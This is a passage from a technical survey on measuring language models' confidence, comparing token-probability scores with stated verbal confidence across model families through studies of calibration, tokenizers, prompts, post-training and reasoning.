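Newer models seem to follow such instructions better, but their letter probabilities can still depend on the prompt. For each of five models, Kim and Kang held the chosen letter fixed and measured its probability under two prompts, one asking for the letter alone and the other for the letter and a probability. The ECE of the letter probability changed by at most 0.057 for Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B v0.3, Qwen2.5 7B and Ministral 3 8B. For Qwen3.5 9B, the most accurate of the five, it changed by 0.148 on MMLU and 0.343 on SciQ, a set of science questions. A finding about Qwen2.5 would therefore have been a poor guide to Qwen3.5. The experiment does not show how often a newer model's first token contradicts its written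 answer.

### Tokenizers, competing spellings and chat templates

Differences between families can distort scores in three ways, which are easiest to see in the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. A shift adds the same amount to the log-odds of every proposition, and a stretch multiplies them all by the same factor. A reordering changes which propositions score higher than others. For example, a probability of 0.73 has log-odds of 1. A shift of 1 raises it to 0.88, and a stretch by 2.5 raises it to 0.92. The same shift raises a probability of 0.27 to 0.50, but the same stretch lowers it to 0.08.

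Shifts and stretches preserve the ranking of propositions by belief, but a shift can change the ranking of answers by confidence. Suppose a model gives "True" a probability of 0.73 on one question and 0.20 on another. It is more confident in its second answer, "False", at 0.80. A shift of 1 raises the probabilities of "True" to 0.88 and 0.40, so the model is now more confident in its first answer, at 0.88, than in its second, at 0.60.

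Tokenizers affect the length-normalised likelihood. Suppose two models both give the answer "Canberra" a likelihood of 0.49. The length-normalised score is 0.49 for a model whose tokenizer keeps the name whole, but $\sqrt{0.49} = 0.70$ for one whose tokenizer splits it into two tokens. With three tokens, it would be 0.79. Tokenizers usually keep frequent words whole and split rare ones, so the size of the increase varies from answer to answer, which can change how the answers rank. The full-answer likelihood avoids this particular problem.

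It does not avoid competition between spellings. If Model X divides its probability between "Canberra" (0.5) and "It's Canberra" (0.3), and Model Y puts 0.8 on "Canberra", a researcher who scores only the single word will find Model Y more confident. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, describe the usual remedy, which is to add up the likelihoods of all strings $w$ that express the same answer:

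$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{w:\ \phi(w) = y} L(w \mid x)$$

The function $\phi$ assigns each string to the answer it expresses. A researcher can sum only over the strings she has thought of or sampled, and hedged answers such as "Probably" are hard to assign. Each string she misses lowers the score. If a family usually answers in full sentences, these omissions lower its scores overall and also change their order, because some answers have more alternative wordings than others.

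A chat template is the fixed text that a developer's software wraps around each message to mark who is speaking. The model reads this text too, so the same prompt gives two families different inputs. In Kim and Kang's experiments, the templates for Llama 3 and Mistral 7B added no system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation). The Qwen2.5 template added a short one, and the Ministral 3 template added a long one with an unfilled space for the date. Qwen3.5, with its reasoning mode turned off, began each reply with an empty reasoning block. Ministral also often set words in bold, so 342 of its 3,837 scored answers included asterisks.

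Kim and Kang did not isolate the effect of the system prompts, but they did move the word "Answer:" from the end of the user's message to the start of the model's reply. This also put a space before the answer, which could change its first token. The move changed the ECE of the length-normalised likelihood by an average of 0.031 and lowered its AUROC from 0.568 to 0.549. The change in AUROC shows that small differences in layout can slightly reorder scores as well as shift them, even though a template adds the same text to every question.

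### Post-training and reasoning before the answer

Post-training mainly widens the gaps between the scores. Reinforcement learning shifts probability towards the best answer but, as Wagner and Abend note, developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model. This penalty leaves some probability on the alternatives.

A simplified case shows how the two forces combine. Suppose that a base model gives "True" a probability $b$, and that "True" is right on a share $b$ of such questions. Training gives a reward of 1 for each correct answer and subtracts $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The new probability $q$ that maximises the total satisfies

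$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} = \ln\frac{b}{1-b} + \frac{2b-1}{\beta}$$

If $b$ is 0.6, $q$ is 0.69 when $\beta$ is 0.5, and 0.92 when $\beta$ is 0.1. Two families with the same belief would therefore get different scores if their developers chose different penalties. The ranking of propositions within each family would stay the same, because $q$ always rises with $b$. This kind of stretching of the logits also explains why dividing them by 2.5 repaired the calibration of Anthropic's early RLHF models.

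Real post-training may also reorder scores. Matta and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 70B with Nemotron, a version with additional RLHF, and found that AUROC fell from 0.591 to 0.498, which is chance level. But they used only 200 questions and measured confidence by the share of sampled answers that agreed, not by logits.

Reasoning models add a further complication because they write out intermediate text before they answer. If $r$ is a passage of reasoning, the model's overall probability of giving answer $y$ is

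$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, r)$$

The logits at the answer position give only $P(y \mid x, r)$ for the one passage the model wrote. Suppose the model concludes "True" in seven of ten passages and "False" in three, and then gives its conclusion a probability of 0.99. The overall probability of "True" is $0.7 \times 0.99 + 0.3 \times 0.01 \approx 0.70$, but a single reading will be either 0.99 or 0.01 because the uncertainty is now in which passage the model writes. This changes how questions rank by confidence, since a question on which the model always reaches the same conclusion also gets 0.99.

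Researchers can estimate the whole sum by sampling many passages and counting the answers. For the Qwen reasoning model that Matta and colleagues tested, nearly all P(True) scores were at the extremes. Calibration error, measured with a version of the ECE that squares the differences, was 0.700 for P(True) and 0.251 for the share of sampled answers. These results fit the explanation, but the experiment did not separate the effect of reasoning from that of post-training.

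### The same answers scored under different prompts

Kim and Kang also used their fixed answers to compare the two kinds of measure. They took both the answers and the stated probabilities from a single prompt, which asked for a guess and the probability that it was correct. The table shows how the length-normalised likelihood of these answers varied with the text preceding them, averaged over 20 combinations of five models and four datasets.

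| Text before the answer | Mean score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone, with "Answer:" ending the user's message | 0.149 | 0.568 |
| Question alone, with "Answer:" opening the reply | 0.185 | 0.549 |
| Request for a short guess, with "Answer:" opening the reply | 0.562 | 0.722 |
| Request for a guess and its probability, with "Guess:" opening the reply | 0.732 | 0.757 |

The AUROC of the stated probabilities was 0.702 in every row, so the verbal measure ranked answers better than the logit-based measure in the first two rows and worse in the last two. Between the first and last rows, the better measure changed in 13 of the 20 combinations, and in 8 of these the confidence intervals supported a different measure under each prompt. Most of the logit-based measure's improvement came from asking for a short guess, and also asking for a probability hardly affected the ranking.

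The average ECE was almost the same under the first and last prompts, at 0.309 and 0.308, but in individual combinations it changed by an average of 0.287. The low scores after the bare question were closer to the accuracy of models that were usually wrong, and the high scores under the last prompt were closer to the accuracy of models that were usually right. The last prompt gave the better calibration in 8 of the 10 combinations with accuracy above 50% and in none of those with accuracy below 50%. A study that compares an accurate family with a less accurate one could therefore find either one better calibrated, depending on the prompt.

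The prompt also affected some models more than others. Asking for a short guess raised the AUROC by 0.060 for Mistral 7B and by 0.225 for Qwen2.5 7B. Moving from the first prompt to the last had at least as large an overall effect in Qwen2.5 models of up to 72 billion parameters. The effect was smaller in base models, where the AUROC rose in only 9 of 20 combinations. The base-model results are less reliable because many replies were unusable, and Kim and Kang could keep only 12% of the questions for Ministral and 16% for Llama.

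The score also depends on where the answer came from. Kim and Kang compared each original answer with the same model's answer to the same question under the short-guess prompt. The two answers scored almost the same after the bare question, but the original answers scored 0.187 higher on average under the prompt that had produced them. A proposition chosen by a researcher has no such advantage, so its likelihood is not on the same scale as a model's confidence in its own answers.

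Some researchers score the dataset's reference answer instead of the model's own. Under the last prompt, scoring the reference answer lowered the average score from 0.732 to 0.273 but raised the AUROC from 0.757 to 0.783. The higher AUROC is misleading because the reference answer's likelihood partly reflects whether the model agrees with the answer key. The reference answer scored 0.460 on average when the model was right and 0.105 when it was wrong. Computing this score also requires the answer key, so it can't be used to judge answers when no key is available.

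Kim and Kang tested mostly small open models on short English questions, and the models did not reason before answering. The numbers may differ for larger reasoning models, but the study shows that changing the prompt alone can reverse a conclusion about which measure works better.

### The argument against token probabilities as beliefs about the world

Wagner and Abend argue that token probabilities would often be the wrong quantity even if researchers could control all of these influences. They use the example of a biased coin, which can be made concrete by supposing that it lands heads 60% of the time. A language model could do three different things with this fact:

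- It could continue a text about the coin in the way people usually write. The probability of "heads" would then reflect how often people mention heads, which need not be 60%.
- It could predict the next toss. Always saying "heads" is right 60% of the time, whereas saying it 60% of the time is right only 52% of the time ($0.6^2 + 0.4^2$). A model trained for accuracy should therefore give "heads" a probability of 1.
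- It could state that the probability of heads is 60%.

Only the probability a model states is meant to express the probability of the event. On this view, a post-trained model that gives "heads" a token probability near 1 when predicting a coin flip is making its best guess, not being overconfident. Wagner and Abend say that calling this a calibration failure is a category error. The token probability would match the probability of the event only if the model had a correct belief and chose its answers at random in proportion to that belief. Choosing at random this way lowers accuracy.

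Base models have a different problem, because they learn from what people write, and people don't report everything they see. Wagner and Abend cite evidence that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow.

Wagner and Abend conclude that researchers should ask models for probabilities directly, unless they train a separate estimator. The abstract of *Position* on the conference website calls asking directly the only theoretically sound method, while the May 2026 version calls it "a theoretically sound method". Wagner and Abend concede that the probabilities models state are often poorly calibrated. They attribute this to the models' knowledge and reasoning, which developers can improve, and see no comparable fix for token probabilities except changing the training data or the objective.

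A logit-based score can measure belief without being equal to it. If post-training put all the probability on the best guess, every answer would score 1, and the AUROC for distinguishing right answers from wrong ones would be 0.5. Kim and Kang found an AUROC of 0.757 under the prompt that had produced the answers, higher than that of the stated probabilities. The logits evidently retain information about which answers are likely to be right, and a researcher with an answer key can recalibrate them for a particular model and prompt.

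The argument is also weaker for base models answering exam questions. In exam texts, the letter printed after "Answer:" is nearly always the correct one, so a model that predicts this letter accurately is estimating which option is correct. Wagner and Abend accept that token probabilities can match event probabilities when the training text reports events faithfully. Early base models were well calibrated on lettered multiple-choice questions, which suggests that exam texts come close to meeting this condition.

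Stated probabilities also depend on training, because a model learns to give accurate reports only if its training rewards them. The accurate answer to a question about the coin is 60%, but raters who prefer confident replies could teach the model to say 95%.

Much of Wagner and Abend's argument still holds for comparisons between families, though. How far a model has moved from continuing text towards giving its best guess depends on its post-training. If Model X assigns "True" a probability of 0.92 and Model Y assigns it 0.69, the gap may reflect how strongly each developer rewarded correct answers rather than a difference in belief.

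### Access to token probabilities

Researchers can download the weights of open models and read every logit. With closed models, they depend on what the developer's interface returns, which changes between releases. The available evidence on OpenAI's GPT-5 series comes largely from users. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users who tested the interface in spring 2026 found that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 returned the log-probability of the token the model had produced. Requests for two or more alternative tokens worked for GPT-5.1 but caused server errors for the other three, although one user later obtained alternatives from GPT-5.4. A user in *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* reported that the older GPT-4.1 nano accepted a request for the 20 most likely tokens. For Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, also an older model, a user in *Get logprobs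 at output token level* received an error message that the model did not support log-probabilities.

The probability of one token is often not enough to estimate the normalised score. If the interface returns only P(True) = 0.75, P(False) could be anything from 0 to 0.25, so the normalised score could be anything from 0.75 to 1. If P(True) is 0.06, the normalised score could be anything from 0.06 to 1.

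A user in *GPT-5.1/5.2* reports having to turn reasoning off to get log-probabilities, and the successful tests of GPT-5.2 also had it off. OpenAI's *Model guidance* for the later GPT-5.6 gives medium reasoning effort as the default and does not mention token probabilities. Even where logits are available, they may therefore come from a mode that few people use.

Because of these limits, a researcher might use logits for open models such as Llama and Qwen, and stated probabilities for closed ones such as GPT. Any difference she finds could then come from the families or from the measures, which can differ greatly even within a single model. In Kim and Kang's data, the models' average stated confidence was 0.913 for correct answers and 0.813 for wrong ones, while the average length-normalised likelihood of the same answers, given only the question, was 0.149. A study that used stated confidence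 for one family and this likelihood for another could find a large gap even if the models were identical.

Measuring the open models both ways would show how much the two methods differ for them. Subtracting that difference from the closed model's score would assume that it is the same in every family, but the open models already vary in how strongly their logit-based scores depend on the prompt. It is safer to use the verbal measure for every family in the main comparison, with the same prompt and the same reasoning setting where possible, and to use the logits as a separate check on the open models.

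## Verbal measures and what changes them between families

Using the same verbal prompt for every family avoids comparing stated probabilities with logits, but it doesn't put the replies on a common scale. A model's score also depends on the question's format, the numbers and words the model tends to use, and whether its developer trained it to report confidence.

### Numbers, labels and phrases

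Researchers ask a model to state its confidence as a number, a label from a fixed list, or a phrase of its own choosing. They can ask for this together with the answer or in a separate prompt afterwards.

| Format | Example prompt |
|---|---|
| Number, with the answer | "Which city has more inhabitants, Canberra or Hobart? Give your answer and your confidence in it from 0 to 100." |
| Number, afterwards | "Question: Which city has more inhabitants, Canberra or Hobart? Your answer: Canberra. How likely is this answer to be correct, from 0 to 100?" |
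| Labelled category | "Which city has more inhabitants, Canberra or Hobart? Answer, then pick one label for your confidence: unlikely, even chance, likely, almost certain." |
| Probability phrase | "Which city has more inhabitants, Canberra or Hobart? Answer in a sentence that makes clear how sure you are." |

A researcher can convert a confidence score out of 100 into a probability by dividing it by 100. Labels often come with a range, such as 0.8 to 0.9 for "highly likely", and she can use the midpoint. A free phrase has no agreed value, so she has to find out what it means for each model. Asking for confidence after the answer makes models easier to compare, because she can show them all the same answer. If she asks for both together, models that disagree will rate different answers.

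### Saturation in seven small models

In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) tested seven instruction-tuned models on 524 short-answer trivia questions from TriviaQA, having preregistered the hypotheses and analysis plan. Six of the models came from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families, and the seventh was a Llama model that DeepSeek had retrained for reasoning. Cacioli prompted each model for an answer followed by a confidence from 0 to 100. On average, the models reported a confidence of 95 or more in 91.7% of their readable replies, with rates for individual models ranging from 72.4% to 96.8%.

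Before looking at calibration, Cacioli applied a validity screen adapted from clinical questionnaires. The screen divides confidence scores into high and low at 50%. A model fails if more than 95% of its scores fall on one side, if at least 95% of its wrong answers have high scores, or if at least half of its right answers have low scores. All seven models failed. Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B never reported a confidence below 50%.

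The screen is stricter than it needs to be for judging discrimination. A model that always gave 95 to right answers and between 60 and 70 to wrong ones would fail it, despite a perfect AUROC. The high rate of scores at the ceiling is better evidence of a problem, because tied scores can't rank answers. If a score takes only two values, and the lower one goes to a share $a$ of the right answers and a share $b$ of the wrong ones, then

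$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{b-a}{2}$$

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and reports a confidence of 95 for 92 of its answers and 80 for the other eight. Even if all eight are wrong, $b$ is only 8/40 and the AUROC is 0.60. Cacioli measured AUROCs ranging from 0.527 for Qwen2.5 3B to 0.683 for Llama 3.1 8B.

Averaged over the seven models, stated confidence tracked question difficulty, with a rank correlation of 0.50. Cacioli concludes that the models hold information about each question that their stated confidence fails to convey, but this average is computed from stated confidences, so they must convey some of it. Pooling several models makes that information easier to detect.

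Cacioli also tried ten verbal labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and judged that six of the seven models stopped answering properly. Five of the six had accuracies between 0.2% and 4.2%, compared with between 59% and 76% in the numerical format. The sixth, the DeepSeek model, gave only 71 readable replies, of which 25.4% were correct. The remaining model, Llama 3.1 8B, kept an accuracy of 65.2%, but on only 161 readable replies.

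The wording of the prompt may be the cause. It told the models to rate "the answer above" without explanation, although they had not answered yet, so a model that took it literally would have replied with a label and no answer. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) used nearly the same wording but placed the question and the model's earlier answer above it. In that setup, Qwen2.5 7B gave labels with an ECE of 0.06 and an AUROC of 0.65. In Cacioli's experiment, the same model's accuracy was 0.8%. The labels themselves are therefore probably not the cause.

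These results show that saturation under a short prompt occurs in more than one model family, but they are much weaker evidence about frontier models. Cacioli used quantised models, whose weights are stored at reduced precision (here roughly five bits each) so that they fit on a home computer. The study did not include full-precision versions or larger models, so it cannot separate the effects of precision and size, although Cacioli reports from earlier work that quantisation has little effect on AUROC. It also covered only trivia questions, and the models always produced their most probable reply.

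### Default numbers and the choice of scale

Larger models also repeat a few numbers, but their scores are more informative. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models how confident they were in their answers to exam questions, school mathematics and questions that invite common misconceptions. Each model's three most frequent numbers accounted for 78% to 92% of its replies. The table gives averages over the three question sets. Its last three columns show a measure of self-monitoring on three scales.

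| Model | Most frequent number | Share of replies | Accuracy at that number | AUROC | Efficiency, 0–100 | Efficiency, 0–20 | Efficiency, 60–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42% | 85% | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 36% | 79% | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3 235B | 95 | 51% | 83% | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 39% | 76% | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.59 |
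| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68% | 79% | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3 30B | 100 | 56% | 71% | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.43 |

Answers that Llama 4 Maverick rated 90 were as likely to be right as answers that Gemini 3.1 Pro rated 100. Answers that GPT-5.2 rated 95 were right more often than those Gemini rated 100. Accuracy is not the same as belief, but these results make it hard to read the ratings on a common scale, and a cut-off at 95 would treat the models very differently. Default ratings can also differ within a family, as they do for the two Qwen3 models.

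The efficiency measure comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people distinguish two kinds of case. Dai and Wang choose a cut-off, such as 0.9, and find the share $h$ of right answers and the share $f$ of wrong answers whose confidence exceeds it. They then compute

$$\text{meta-}d' = \Phi^{-1}(h) - \Phi^{-1}(f)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a share into a position on the standard normal curve. If 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones exceed the cut-off, meta-$d'$ is 0.84 + 0.25 = 1.09. Efficiency is meta-$d'$ divided by $d'$, a similar quantity meant to represent performance on the task itself. A value of 1 means that the stated confidence uses all the available information.

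Every model did better on the 0–20 scale than on 0–100, including a seventh model, Llama 3 8B, which rose from 0.71 to 0.79. Calibration error fell too, for example from 0.08 to 0.05 for GPT-5.2. Part of the gain in efficiency may be an artefact of the cut-off. On a 0–10 scale only a 10 exceeds 0.9, but on a 0–20 scale both 19 and 20 do. Dai and Wang also compute $d'$ from the same confidence scores, split at a different point, so the ratio depends on how a model uses the scale.

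The models ranked in nearly the same order on confidence scales of 0–20 and 0–100, but the order changed on a scale of 60–100. Qwen3 235B had a higher efficiency than Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 3.1 Pro on the standard scale but a lower one on the 60–100 scale. The models gave mostly high numbers on that scale, even though the prompt stated that 60 meant no confidence. On an unusual scale of 3–38, between 9% and 21% of replies fell well outside the permitted range, and most were still multiples of five. A model's score therefore partly reflects how well it adapts to unfamiliar instructions.

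### What "unlikely" means, and how often "probably" is right

Phrases avoid the preference for round numbers, but models differ in what they mean by them. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) studied the meaning of such phrases, not confidence in answers, by asking 19 models to rate each of eleven expressions from 0 to 100, ten times. On average, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people but gave most of them higher numbers. The biggest gap was for "possible", which was about 51 for the models and 37 for people. For "unlikely" and "improbable", a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and Llama 3 8B were furthest from the human values.

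If "likely" and "unlikely" were exact opposites, their two numbers would add up to 100. The models' totals averaged about 96, with a standard deviation of 5 points between models, and the human total was 85. Asking for an explanation made each model's numbers more consistent but increased the differences between models. Converting phrases with a single table of human values would therefore introduce an error that varies by model.

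Converting a model's phrases to numbers using its own values works only if the model uses the phrases consistently. Petridis and colleagues tested this by giving a model a number, asking for a matching phrase, and then asking in a separate conversation what number the phrase stood for. If a model turns 30 into "unlikely" and "unlikely" into 20, the error is 10. The average error was 4.5 for GPT-5.5 and 27.7 for Llama 3 8B. Always answering 50 would give an average error of 25 for numbers spread evenly from 0 to 100. For Mistral 7B, the recovered numbers were not statistically distinguishable from random pairings.

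Model size seems to affect the error at least as much as family does. The error was 7.6 for the larger Gemma 4 model in the study and 20.7 for the smaller one. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 it was 6.0, and for Claude Haiku 4.5 it was 15.0. The models ran at their providers' default temperatures, so differences in those defaults may explain some of the differences in error.

Another way to give a phrase a value is to measure how often answers containing it are right. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025) did this for seven models on seven question sets in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*. GPT-4o wrote "fairly certain" in 31 answers to one set, and 20 of them were right, which gave the phrase a value of 65% for that set. These values changed considerably between question sets. When Liu and colleagues used values from one set to predict accuracy on new questions from the same set, the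 calibration error averaged 8.2%. On other sets, the error was 17.7%.

The models' numerical confidence had an error of 16.6%, but the comparison favors the phrases because Liu and colleagues fitted the phrases' values to observed accuracy and left the numbers as the models gave them. Fitting the numbers on the same data would probably have reduced their error too.

Some of the instability comes from differences in question difficulty. If a model says "probably" about as often on hard questions as on easy ones, its "probably" answers will be right less often on the hard ones. But the ranking of phrases by accuracy also changed. The rank correlation between question sets averaged only 0.21, where 1 would mean the same order every time, and ranged from 0.11 for Mistral 7B to 0.37 for Qwen2.5 32B. Even within one model, then, no fixed table for converting phrases to probabilities would work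 for every subject. Stronger models used their phrases more consistently, and this difference would also affect a comparison between a strong and a weak family.

### How a model produces the number

When asked for its confidence, a model could make up a guess or draw on an estimate it has already formed. Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for such an estimate inside Google's Gemma 3 27B. Their prompt contained a question, the model's earlier answer, a line break and then the request for confidence. At each position, a language model of this kind can use only the text up to that point, so its activations at the line break cannot depend on the request that follows.

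When the researchers copied the activations at the line break from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one, the stated confidence fell more than when they copied them from another high-confidence question. The same swap one token later did not have this effect.

They also blocked information from moving between certain positions. Blocking the direct route from the question and answer to the last position of the prompt changed about 10% of replies, no more than in a control experiment. With a shorter prompt, blocking the route from the line break to the last position changed up to 21%. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model forms an estimate just after the answer and retrieves it when asked. However, most replies did not change, and the researchers accept that other routes may contribute.

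This estimate contains information beyond the token probabilities. Six measures based on the answer tokens' probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, and the activations at the line break explained a further 38%. A verbal measure can therefore contain information about an answer that is missing from the answer's likelihood.

Experiments with Qwen2.5 7B and the reasoning model Magistral Small 24B also found an estimate at the line break, though changing the activations had a weaker effect in Qwen. The study does not test whether equal estimates lead to equal reports in different families, and two models can store an estimate in the same place but turn it into different numbers.

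### Reasoning before the report

Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, argue that a model has no such estimate and can report its confidence reliably only after exploring alternative answers in writing. They used 270 questions to test a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had retrained for reasoning. They controlled the length of the reasoning by cutting it off at a limit or by adding "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop early.

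The AUROC of stated confidence was 0.56 without reasoning and 0.80 with 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning. Average confidence stayed at about 95% for right answers and fell to about 80% for wrong ones. Accuracy also rose, from 41% to 63%, so the model was rating a different set of answers. The result for factual questions is more convincing, because 200 tokens of reasoning raised the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84 while accuracy barely changed.

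Podolak and Verma then gave the reasoning to another model, GPT-4o-mini, and had it predict the final answer. The uncertainty of its predictions identified wrong answers almost as well as the first model's confidence did (AUROC 0.84 versus 0.85). The researchers take this as evidence that the first model's confidence comes from the written reasoning.

That conclusion goes too far, because an AUROC of 0.66 on factual questions without reasoning is already above chance, and the experiments on Gemma found an internal estimate in a model that did not reason before it reported. The two scores also had a rank correlation of only 0.57, so the other model did not reproduce the confidence exactly. More plausibly, models have some estimate before they reason, and reasoning adds to it. Either way, a researcher who lets only one family reason may find a gap in discrimination that has little to do with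 the families themselves.

### Training a model to state its confidence

A developer can also train the report directly. ConfTuner, a method from Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, has a model answer a question and state a confidence from 0 to 100. It reads the probability $q_i$ that the model gives to each possible number $i$, and computes a loss from whether the answer was right ($y = 1$) or wrong ($y = 0$):

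$$\ell(q, y) = \sum_{i=0}^{100} q_i \left(y - \frac{i}{100}\right)^2$$

Suppose the model gives the number 90 a probability of 0.8 and the number 50 a probability of 0.2. The loss is 0.8 × 0.81 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.70 if the answer is wrong and 0.06 if it is right. Training adjusts the model to reduce this loss over many questions.

The loss rewards accurate reports. If answers to questions of a certain kind are right with probability $\eta$, the expected loss is

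$$\eta(1-\eta) + \sum_{i=0}^{100} q_i \left(\eta - \frac{i}{100}\right)^2$$

The report affects only the sum, which is smallest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to $\eta$. For answers that are right 60% of the time, the expected loss is 0.33 if the model always reports 90 and 0.24 if it always reports 60.

Li and colleagues trained three models on HotpotQA, a set of multi-step questions, and tested them on it and four other question sets. The table shows the average ECE of the models' stated confidence.

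| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.277 | 0.108 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.378 | 0.287 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.439 | 0.188 |

The same method helped all three models, but by very different amounts. Qwen was better calibrated than Ministral before the training and worse calibrated afterwards, so a researcher would rank these families differently before and after it. The gap between Llama and Qwen also grew, from 0.10 to 0.18.

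The training also improved AUROC, which a uniform reduction in confidence would leave unchanged, so the models learned more than to use lower numbers. The improvement carried over when the models had to answer with "high", "medium" or "low". The models may have learned to use information that their reports had previously left out, or they may have learned which kinds of question they tend to get wrong. Calibration and AUROC alone cannot distinguish these explanations.

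A difference in stated confidence between families can therefore come from training to report confidence. If only Model X has had such training, X might say 70 and Model Y 95 for the same degree of belief. Recalibrating both models against an answer key would correct much of this difference for confidence in their own answers. It might not work for belief in a proposition such as "Canberra has more inhabitants than Hobart", because ConfTuner rewards a model only for correctly judging its own answers.

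## Whether the two measures agree with each other and with behaviour

If a verbal score and a logit-based score both measure a model's belief, they should correlate, and each should help predict what the model does. Calibration and AUROC don't test this, because they compare scores with an answer key. Researchers have therefore compared the two scores directly and given models chances to bet, look something up or withhold an answer.

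### Convergent and discriminant validity

A measure has convergent validity if it agrees with other ways of measuring the same construct, and discriminant validity if it does not agree too closely with measures of other constructs. Campbell and Fiske proposed judging both from one table of correlations in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959). According to Trochim's *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, they wanted to give researchers a practical procedure, which earlier theory about construct validity had lacked.

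Suppose a researcher uses a verbal and a logit-based measure to test how strongly 60 models believe each of two unrelated propositions, "Canberra has more inhabitants than Hobart" and "The Danube is longer than the Rhine". She then correlates the scores across the models. The numbers are invented, and each score's reliability is in brackets.

| | Canberra, verbal | Danube, verbal | Canberra, logit-based | Danube, logit-based |
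|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra, verbal | (0.85) | | | |
| Danube, verbal | 0.60 | (0.82) | | |
| Canberra, logit-based | 0.35 | 0.15 | (0.90) | |
| Danube, logit-based | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.50 | (0.88) |

The verbal and logit-based measures of the same belief correlate at 0.35 for Canberra and 0.32 for the Danube. Both correlations exceed those between different beliefs measured in different ways (0.15 and 0.12), so the measures reflect something specific to each proposition. But verbal scores for different beliefs correlate at 0.60, and logit-based scores for different beliefs at 0.50. A model's stated probability for Canberra therefore predicts its stated probability for the Danube better than it predicts its logit-based score for Canberra. This is probably because some models state high numbers for everything. If so, comparing these models would mostly measure differences in their reporting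 habits.

More capable models might also believe both propositions more strongly, since both are true. That would raise every correlation between different beliefs, including the correlations of 0.15 and 0.12, so it can't explain why the correlations within one method are so much higher.

### Thirty models on ten tasks

Zhang and colleagues measured how well verbal and logit-based confidence agree in 30 models. On eight multiple-choice tasks, including grammar, paraphrase, causal reasoning and general knowledge, each model chose an answer and rated its confidence in it from 0 to 10. The logit-based score was the probability the model assigned to the chosen option. The study did not measure correlations between different constructs.

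Three kinds of agreement were examined. Association is the correlation between the two scores, magnitude agreement is the distance between them, and calibration compares a score with the answer key. Scores can agree in one of these ways but not another. If a model's verbal score is always its logit-based score plus 0.2, the correlation is perfect but the distance is large. If the verbal score is always 0.90 and the logit-based score varies between 0.88 and 0.92, the distance is tiny, but the verbal score contains no information about which answers have the higher probability.

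Zhang and colleagues averaged each score within each setting (a combination of model, task and prompt). Across settings, the verbal and logit-based averages correlated at 0.48. Much of this correlation arose because instruction-tuned models usually scored higher than base models on both measures. Within each of these two groups, the correlation was much lower.

| | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
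|---|---|---|
| Correlation between setting averages | 0.26 | −0.005 |
| Average correlation across questions | 0.118 | 0.172 |
| Distance between the two scores | 0.241 | 0.271 |
| ECE of verbal confidence | 0.191 | 0.287 |
| ECE of logit-based confidence | 0.129 and 0.140 (two prompts) | 0.286 |

For individual questions, the correlation between the two measures averaged only 0.135 across all settings, so one score accounts for about 2% of the variation in the other. Instruction-tuned models had a slightly higher correlation, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.054). Their distance and verbal ECE were also higher, and those differences were significant. Their logit-based confidence was as badly calibrated as their verbal confidence, so neither measure is an obvious standard for judging the other.

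The comparison between base and instruction-tuned models is partly confounded by differences in their prompts. The prompts for base models included two worked examples with confidence scores of 5 and 6, or 4 and 5, while those for instruction-tuned models included a single 2 as an example of the format. Zhang and colleagues found that the example scores affected both accuracy and association, and chose these scores to balance the two.

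The other two tasks asked for free answers, and verbal confidence was compared with semantic entropy, which is high when a model's sampled answers differ in meaning. On TriviaQA, the correlation between verbal confidence and low semantic entropy was higher for the instruction-tuned version in nine of ten pairs of Llama and Mistral models, reaching 0.59 for Llama 3.2 3B. On CoQA, which asks questions about a passage, the base models' correlations were all between −0.15 and 0.06. However, the worked examples in the prompts had random confidence scores. A base model that continued this pattern would also have produced arbitrary scores, so its low correlation may come from the prompt.

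In a further experiment, which bears on discriminant validity, the researchers placed a short remark before the task and measured its effect on three models. Praise such as "Your last answer was perfect" raised average verbal confidence from 8.43 to 8.81 and cut its correlation with logit-based confidence from 0.27 to 0.13. Criticism also raised verbal confidence, to 8.61, and an irrelevant sentence raised it to 8.65. None of these remarks is evidence about the answer to the next question, so a verbal score that responds to them partly measures something other than the model's belief about that answer.

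### Families, versions and restricted range

The measures agreed best in Qwen and worst in Llama. The table gives averages for base models.

| | Llama | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation across questions | 0.081 | 0.137 | 0.180 |
| Distance between the two scores | 0.274 | 0.259 | 0.218 |
| ECE of verbal confidence | 0.261 | 0.219 | 0.186 |

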